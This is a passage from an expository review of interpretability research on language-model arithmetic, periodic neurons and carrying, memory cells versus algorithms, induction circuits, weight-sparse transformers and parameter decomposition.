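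They then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 (0.2% of the layer) that wrote most strongly in the directions that carried the sum. Removing these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing every other neuron in the layer left it at 86%. The other layers stayed intact, so these neurons can't add on their own, but they account for most of layer 18's contribution to addition. The remaining errors occurred mainly when both numbers were large, which suggests that the selection missed some neurons that represent size.

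Each of the 28 neurons fired periodically as the sum increased, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its value wrote to the circle with the same period. The selection favoured neurons that write information about the sum, but it did not require these periods to match. For 18 + 4, the neurons with a period of 10 together produced a vector at the angle for 2, the last digit of 22.

A periodic neuron detects a remainder, like the heuristics of Nikankin and colleagues, and also contributes to a position on a circle, as the trigonometric account requires. Removing two neurons with a period of 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. This is expected from the sum of waves, because without the wave of period 2, the lead of a number ending in 5 over its neighbours falls from 0.38 to 0.18.

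The study also suggests how a gated layer could combine two numbers. On questions about months, weekdays or times, the gate vector in about 17 of the 28 neurons responded to one input and the second input vector responded to the other, so the neuron could multiply the two. But on ordinary sums, both vectors in every neuron responded to both numbers. The study therefore only partly explains how these neurons add, and it covers only one model.

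### Networks trained only to add

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic can learn to carry. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer networks on sums of three-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. The first layer mostly added the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer determined which columns needed a carried 1, and the final feed-forward layer added it.

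Ablating that last layer gave the result this account predicts. Digits that needed no carried 1 were still right 89–99% of the time, while 86–100% of those that needed one were exactly 1 too low. However, the networks had not learned a fully general procedure. They could handle six-digit numbers only after seeing a few longer examples in training or after further training.

Long chains of carries are harder still. In 555 + 448, the carry from the last column passes through both of the others, but the model has to write the leftmost digit first. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describe a procedure that deals with this by marking a column as uncertain when its digits add up to 9:

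| Column | Digits | Sum | Carry from these digits alone | Carry once resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | Uncertain | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | Uncertain | 1 |
| Ones | 5 + 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

An uncertain column has the same carry as the column to its right, so the first digit of the answer is 1. The hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9 + 1 and leave 0, which gives 1003. An earlier one-layer model without the "uncertain" option answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

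Quirke and colleagues trained 46 networks with two to four layers on numbers of up to 15 digits. Twenty-nine made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. All 27 accurate networks that could add contained the parts the procedure requires, although in different attention heads. In one five-digit network, keeping 48 of 152 components and replacing the rest with their averages preserved 94% of the accuracy. Keeping 48 random components preserved none. A harsher test replaced the other components with activations from other problems, and the original 48 then preserved 62% of the accuracy.

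These networks learned long carries partly because Quirke and colleagues added extra examples of them to the training data. Two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so four such columns in a row occur about once in 10,000 cases. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) finds a representation of the carry in a small network trained to multiply. To reconcile the results, it similarly suggests that large language models may rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

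### Digits and carries in language models

How a model splits numbers into tokens could also matter. Llama 3 represents 347 as one token, so it has no separate digits to line up. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to models that use one token per digit. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the choice of tokens determines whether waves appear.

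Language models seem to treat digits separately, however numbers are tokenized. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of feed-forward neurons for units, tens and hundreds, both in models that read digits one by one and in models that read whole numbers at once. Intervening on one group changed the corresponding digit of the answer. This fits the separate path for the last digit in Claude, but it doesn't show how information passes from one digit to the next.

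Language models also show signs of carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines models adding several numbers at once and finds that the vectors leading to the same digit form separate groups depending on the incoming carry. The models therefore represent some information about the carry, although the grouping alone doesn't show that they add it in a separate step. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work on long sums, such as ten-digit ones, in which wrong digits tend to be off by one. That work attributes the errors to noise that pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. A model could therefore use approximate size for short sums and something closer to carrying for long ones. Beckmann and Queloz argue more generally that heuristics and more compact mechanisms coexist in the same model.

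### Experiments that could separate the accounts

For short sums, the heuristics, the helix and the parallel paths are mostly compatible. The main dispute is whether waves explain the neurons completely or only approximately. Researchers could test this by replacing the same neurons' activations first with simple on-off rules and then with fitted waves, using the same number of adjustable parameters for each. The better description would be the one that preserved more accuracy on new pairs of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something close to the wave replacement in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons instead of replacing them with their rules, so their experiments don't cover the rule replacement.

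Another useful test would be to shift the first number's position on the period-10 circle by one step and leave the rest of its vector unchanged. If the model adds by rotation, the last digit of the answer should increase by one, with 9 becoming 0, whatever the second number is. We would have no reason to expect such a regular change from unrelated rules. Feucht and colleagues made a similar change to the model's representation of the sum and moved Llama's answers towards chosen targets, but they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, so it is less certain how much the waves determine the answer in ordinary use.

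A model that adds by carrying should make different errors from one that uses parallel paths. Leaving out the carry in 36 + 59 gives 85, but the same mistake can't happen in 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. With parallel paths, a poor estimate of the sum's size could make either answer 10 too high or too low. If the carry signal is noisy rather than missing, most carrying errors should still occur when the ones digits add up to about 9 or 10. Errors in estimated size should depend much less on the ones digits. Researchers could check this by sorting a model's wrong answers, without looking inside the network.

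## Memories and algorithms compared as units of explanation

The key-value formula fits every feed-forward layer, even one with random weights, so it can't explain why training produced particular keys and values. This is the best argument against treating the formula as an explanation. For example, a network trained on modular addition consists of ordinary memory cells, but someone who read a complete list of them would still not know how the network adds.

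### The addition network as a list of cells

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives an explicit formula for weights that add modulo $p$ in a network with one hidden layer. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) writes the network's output as a sum over neurons, which amounts to the key-value form. The neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, which keeps the algebra short. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, a cell of frequency $k$ has

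- a key with an entry $\cos(wa+\varphi)$ for each possible first number $a$ and an entry $\cos(wb+\varphi')$ for each possible second number $b$
- a value with an entry $\cos(wc+\varphi+\varphi')$ for each possible answer $c$.

Its memory coefficient is $[\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi')]^2$. The phases $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$ differ from cell to cell.

A square is never negative, so each cell favours the same answer whatever the two numbers are. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the right answer is 1, and nine cells of frequency 1 that combine phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees in every possible way. Cells whose phases add up to the same angle, ignoring full turns, have the same value:

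| Phases $(\varphi, \varphi')$ | Total coefficient for 3 + 5 | Answer the value favours |
|---|---|---|
| (0°, 0°), (120°, 240°), (240°, 120°) | 4.87 | 0 |
| (0°, 120°), (120°, 0°), (240°, 240°) | 0.03 | 5 |
| (0°, 240°), (120°, 120°), (240°, 0°) | 4.10 | 2 |

None of the nine cells favours 1. But when the network adds up their contributions, 1 scores 4.5 and the next best answers, 0 and 2, score 2.8. The reason is an identity that no single cell reveals:

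$$[\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi')]^2\cos(wc+\varphi+\varphi') = \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \dots$$

Every omitted term contains a phase. These terms cancel exactly over the nine cells, and *To grok or not to grok* shows that they also vanish over many cells with random phases. The first term has no phase, so it is the same in every cell and adds up to $\tfrac92\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the nine cells.

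The identity also explains why the phase of each value is the sum of the two phases in its key, which would look like a coincidence in a list of cells. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem that this relation holds in any sufficiently wide network of this type that maximises the right answer's lead. The differences between frequencies are partly a matter of labelling, since McCracken and colleagues show that reordering the numbers can make a neuron of any frequency look like one of frequency 1.

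Researchers who know the algorithm can also say what to expect in other networks, because the explanation stays much the same even when the cells differ. Li and colleagues' theorem about single-frequency neurons covers sums of several numbers. When they trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, its neurons again specialised in single frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* ranked frequencies by the strength of a network's first-layer weights, without running any inputs, and then kept or removed the leading ones. The ordinary network and one trained with a modified learning rule both depended on their leading frequencies, but the second spread this dependence over more of them.

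For ReLU networks, Yip and colleagues could shorten the description of the layer only after sorting its neurons by the direction that matters for the output and treating them as samples of one curve. They believe some of these steps could help with other feed-forward layers, even if nobody can derive a formula for them.

### How much a rule saves

The table for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, since it has 12,769 entries of $\log_2 113 = 6.82$ bits each. The sum of five cosines that Nanda and colleagues fitted to their main model takes about 110 bits, plus a line or two for the formula. Choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes about 29 of those bits, and the five weights take 80, at 16 bits each.

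A table of arbitrary facts allows no such saving. If every table of 87,000 bits is equally likely, fewer than one in a thousand has a description that is more than 10 bits shorter, because there are too few short descriptions. The sports of the 1,500 athletes in the *Fact Finding* study take at most about 2,400 bits to record, and hints from surnames would reduce this only a little.

The better unit of explanation therefore depends first on whether the data follow a rule. Beckmann and Queloz draw a similar distinction between a model that connects features into separate facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player, and a model with a compact circuit that ties many facts together. They use the term "principled understanding" only for the second.

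However, a network trained on data that follow a rule may not have learned the rule. A network that has memorised its training pairs but has not yet grokked has the same training data as one that has grokked, yet the cosine formula would predict its answers on new pairs badly. The bit count shows how short an explanation could be, but only experiments on a particular network can show whether the short explanation applies to it.

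### What memories offer where no rule is known

On ordinary text, memory cells and trained features are often the only units available, because nobody knows an algorithm for a task like continuing an encyclopedia article. Without any hypothesis about what a feed-forward layer does, a researcher can still find the text that activates each key most strongly and list the tokens that each value promotes. Researchers found the trigonometric algorithm, by contrast, because they already knew the mathematics of modular addition.

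This coverage requires a very long description. At ten words per cell, describing the 65,536 cells in the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied would take about 655,000 words, and the description would still leave out how the cells combine to produce most predictions. Defenders of memories can fairly reply that the length may be unavoidable, because a language contains many idioms, names and spellings, and an explanation of how a model predicts them has to list them somewhere.

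Another objection is that the key-value formula alone can't be falsified, because no layer could contradict it. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. Claims about what the cells contain meet the first requirement. For example, the claim that a value predicts the next token was tested and failed for most cells. The memory view is therefore a testable hypothesis as long as its supporters defend claims about the cells' content, not just their form.

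Supporters of algorithms can also argue that when researchers find no rule, the network may still have one they haven't discovered, as seems to have been the case for modular multiplication. But this argument applies to any behaviour that researchers have failed to explain. It also assumes that the network has only one rule to find, although several algorithms can fit the same small network.

Much of what language models do lies between looking up stored answers and running an algorithm. For example, a list of the neurons that act as arithmetic heuristics is shorter than a table of answers but longer than an algorithm.

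### An algorithm made of associative memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe an induction circuit in a way that removes much of the opposition between memories and algorithms. They trained small transformers on artificial text that usually followed the character-to-character probabilities of Shakespeare. The exceptions were a few "trigger" characters. Each trigger had the same successor throughout a sequence, but the successor changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to read it from the context.

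A two-layer transformer formed an induction head. From a trigger's second occurrence in a sequence onward, it predicted the next token with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% if they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

To see how the weights produce this behaviour, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model, with random, nearly perpendicular embeddings that stay fixed during training. A matrix can then store pairs of them as a sum of outer products. The matrix that computes the induction head's attention scores becomes

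$$W = \sum_k e_k\,(Re_k)^\top .$$

Here $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$, and $Re_k$ is the record that the previous-token head leaves at the next position. If the current token is $i$ and a position has a record of token $j$, the score is $e_i^\top W R e_j$, which is close to 1 if $i=j$ and close to 0 otherwise. The circuit needs three memories of this kind:

| Matrix | Stored pairs | Effect on A B C A |
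|---|---|---|
| Attention scores, layer 1 | Each position with the one before it | B's position receives a record of A |
| Attention scores, layer 2 | Each token with its own record | The last A attends to B's position |
| Output, layer 2 | Each token, as the head reads it, with the same token in the unembedding | The logit of B rises |

Each matrix is a lookup table, and together the three tables carry out the copying algorithm. The feed-forward layer of the simplified model has the same form. It has no non-linearity and stores how likely each character is to follow each other one:

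$$W_F = \sum_{i,j} \log \pi(j\mid i)\; u_j e_i^\top ,$$

where $\pi(j\mid i)$ is that probability and $u_j$ is the unembedding direction of $j$.

In this model, an algorithm is a set of memories whose entries follow a rule. The entries of $W$ all follow the same rule, which matches each token with its own record. If the embeddings were exactly perpendicular and there were as many of them as dimensions, the sum of all the products $e_k e_k^\top$ would be the identity matrix, $W$ would reduce to $R^\top$, and the rule would describe the entire table. $W_F$ holds 4,225 numbers for 65 characters, and no rule produces the habits of English spelling they capture.

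The list is still needed where the rule doesn't fully describe a model's behaviour. When the triggers were the same in every training sequence, the induction head responded only to those triggers, but when they varied, it responded to any repeated character. Someone who knew only the rule would have predicted the same behaviour in both models.

Bietti and colleagues also measured how many of the intended pairs each matrix returned correctly during training. The output matrix learned its pairs first, which it could do while attention was still spread evenly. The attention matrices began learning only after that, with the matching step before the previous-token step. Muşat and colleagues later derived the same order for their simplified transformer.

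Later in training, the output matrix and the feed-forward layer began to compete, and both drifted slightly from the pairs in their intended tables. A linear memory can't store a separate answer for a combination such as "Michael" with "Jordan", because doing so requires a non-linearity. The simplified model also has a single head per layer and no normalisation, so it shows that this kind of description is possible but doesn't show that large models have such clean tables.

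### Positions stored one by one or as a step back

The first table in the circuit pairs each position with the one before it, so the model has to learn a separate entry for every position. Bietti and colleagues found that it learned the early entries much faster. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) analyse an idealised training run with one gradient step per matrix. In that setting, the strength of the entry for position $t$ falls off at least as fast as $1/t$, so the head overlooks patterns late in a text.

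Their alternative gives the model each token's distance back instead of its absolute position. The table then pairs tokens with "one step back", and the entry's strength no longer depends on where the token occurs in the text. In their experiments, this version succeeded on sequences where the absolute-position version failed.

In this version, the entries belong to tokens, so a token that was absent from training has no entry and the mechanism doesn't start. The version with absolute positions can still find the previous token in that case. Anyone would describe the two models as running the same algorithm, but the contents of their memories determine where each one fails.

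Wang and Sato also build the feed-forward layer explicitly as a key-value memory, with token embeddings as keys and log-probabilities of the next token as values. They observe that such a memory can only suppress tokens, because log-probabilities are never positive. This is compatible with the evidence that feed-forward layers in trained models mainly promote tokens. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a memory can store the same preferences with positive numbers.

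### The four tests side by side

The table below applies the four tests to the best-supported results for each unit.

| Unit | Coverage | Interventions | Brevity | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory cells | Every feed-forward layer in form; 3.5% of values at best predict the next token | Removing 28 neurons from one Llama layer cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24% | One entry per neuron | Edited facts carry over to most paraphrases but often not to synonyms |
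| Trained features | 64–70% of the variance in one Gemma layer's output | Replacing one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected | About 16,000 entries for that Gemma layer, few of them active at once | Transcoders reproduce a layer's response to small changes poorly |
| Induction heads | Literal copying, but little of the few-shot ability of larger models | Removing them reduced two models to chance on artificial sequences | One rule, carried out by two kinds of head | The rule works for random tokens that never occurred together in training |
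| Modular-addition algorithm | All 12,769 inputs of one task | Removing ten predicted directions made the model worse than guessing | One formula and five frequencies | The formula holds for the 70% of pairs left out of training |

The modular-addition algorithm does best in the last three columns, but researchers chose modular addition partly because it has a simple rule, whereas memory cells and trained features were tested on ordinary text. The results also come from different models, so the table can't be used to rank the units in general.

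It also overstates how much memory cells explain on their own. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues knew which 28 of the Llama layer's thousands of neurons to remove only because they had first located the directions that carried the sum.

### Training with most weights at zero

A more direct way to combine the two units is to train a network whose cells people can read and whose connections are few enough to trace. Barez and colleagues class this approach as interpretability by design. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

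They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token, while they held all other nodes at their average activation. A node was a single neuron, an attention channel or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the intact model badly damaged its performance.

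The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The explanation needs both the two neurons, as memory cells with readable keys, and an algorithm that finds one piece of stored information and moves it.

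A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding tokens, and applies a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists as if they were flat, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list twice.

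This is one of the better results on the test of new inputs, because the researchers predicted errors that nobody would expect from a model that can count brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use the same method, although a shared mistake doesn't prove it.

Gao and colleagues examined three simple-looking circuits by hand, and each took about a day. Some concepts remained spread over several nodes, especially in harder tasks. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable systems.

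They therefore also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the two models represent related information, but not that they process it in the same way.

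*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.

Sparsity alone may not make a network's circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from a vision transformer that was already trained. The remaining weights fell into more distinct groups, but the circuits for recognising each class of image became no smaller and overlapped just as much. The model and task differ from those of Gao and colleagues, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result suggests that a network has to be sparse during training for its circuits to become simpler.

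### Splitting the weights of a finished model

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and splits its weights into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of outer products,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c\cdot x)\,u_c .$$

Each subcomponent projects the input onto $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. This is the same form as the memories of Bietti and colleagues, but the method has to find the pairs. The subcomponents don't have to correspond to neurons or attention heads, and a matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns. Unlike transcoder features, they add up to the model's weights, apart from a small remainder.

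Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, and training keeps the number of important ones low. Removing subcomponents with no importance must not change the model's prediction. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the method's predecessor, tests this by randomly switching them off, fully or partly. Bushnaq and colleagues add an adversary that searches for the combination of removals that changes the prediction most.

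Testing all combinations is meant to rule out disguised lookup tables. Suppose someone invented a separate set of weights for each training text, and each set reproduced the model's output on that text alone. Any one text would need only one set, so the decomposition would look perfect but reveal nothing about the model. Leaving some of the other sets switched on would expose this, because they would interfere with the output.

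Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at any one position. With only the important ones active, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training computation. Across runs in which the number of available subcomponents varied by up to a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use, however, grew roughly in line with the number available, which suggests that transcoders split patterns ever more finely.

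The method can also separate the steps of an algorithm. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) used an earlier version to recover the two-step induction circuit in a toy model, and also found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found that several heads in one layer attended to recent tokens, and that one pair of subcomponents accounted for this behaviour in all of them. Removing the query half of the pair sharply reduced attention to those tokens. The previous-token step of an induction circuit may therefore not belong to any particular head.

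Knowing what a subcomponent does also makes it possible to edit it. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that helps to complete emoticons and changed the vector it writes so that the model would continue with "o". The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples better balanced the intended change against side effects. They acknowledge picking a favourable case.

The decomposition is less robust than its criterion requires. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 40 after 320 steps, so supposedly unimportant subcomponents can change the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can add up tiny interactions that never matter in practice, but they have no settled standard for how much robustness is enough.

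Researchers can trace which subcomponents influence one another on a given prompt, but the traces don't specify the functions that connect them. Nobody could compute the model's output from the traces alone, the way one can from the formula for modular addition. A list of active weights can also be short even when the computation they perform takes long to describe. Much of the missing detail is in the non-linearities, where subcomponents interact. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study these interactions, and their first results suggest that they may be simpler than the worst case, although they describe this as far from definitive evidence.
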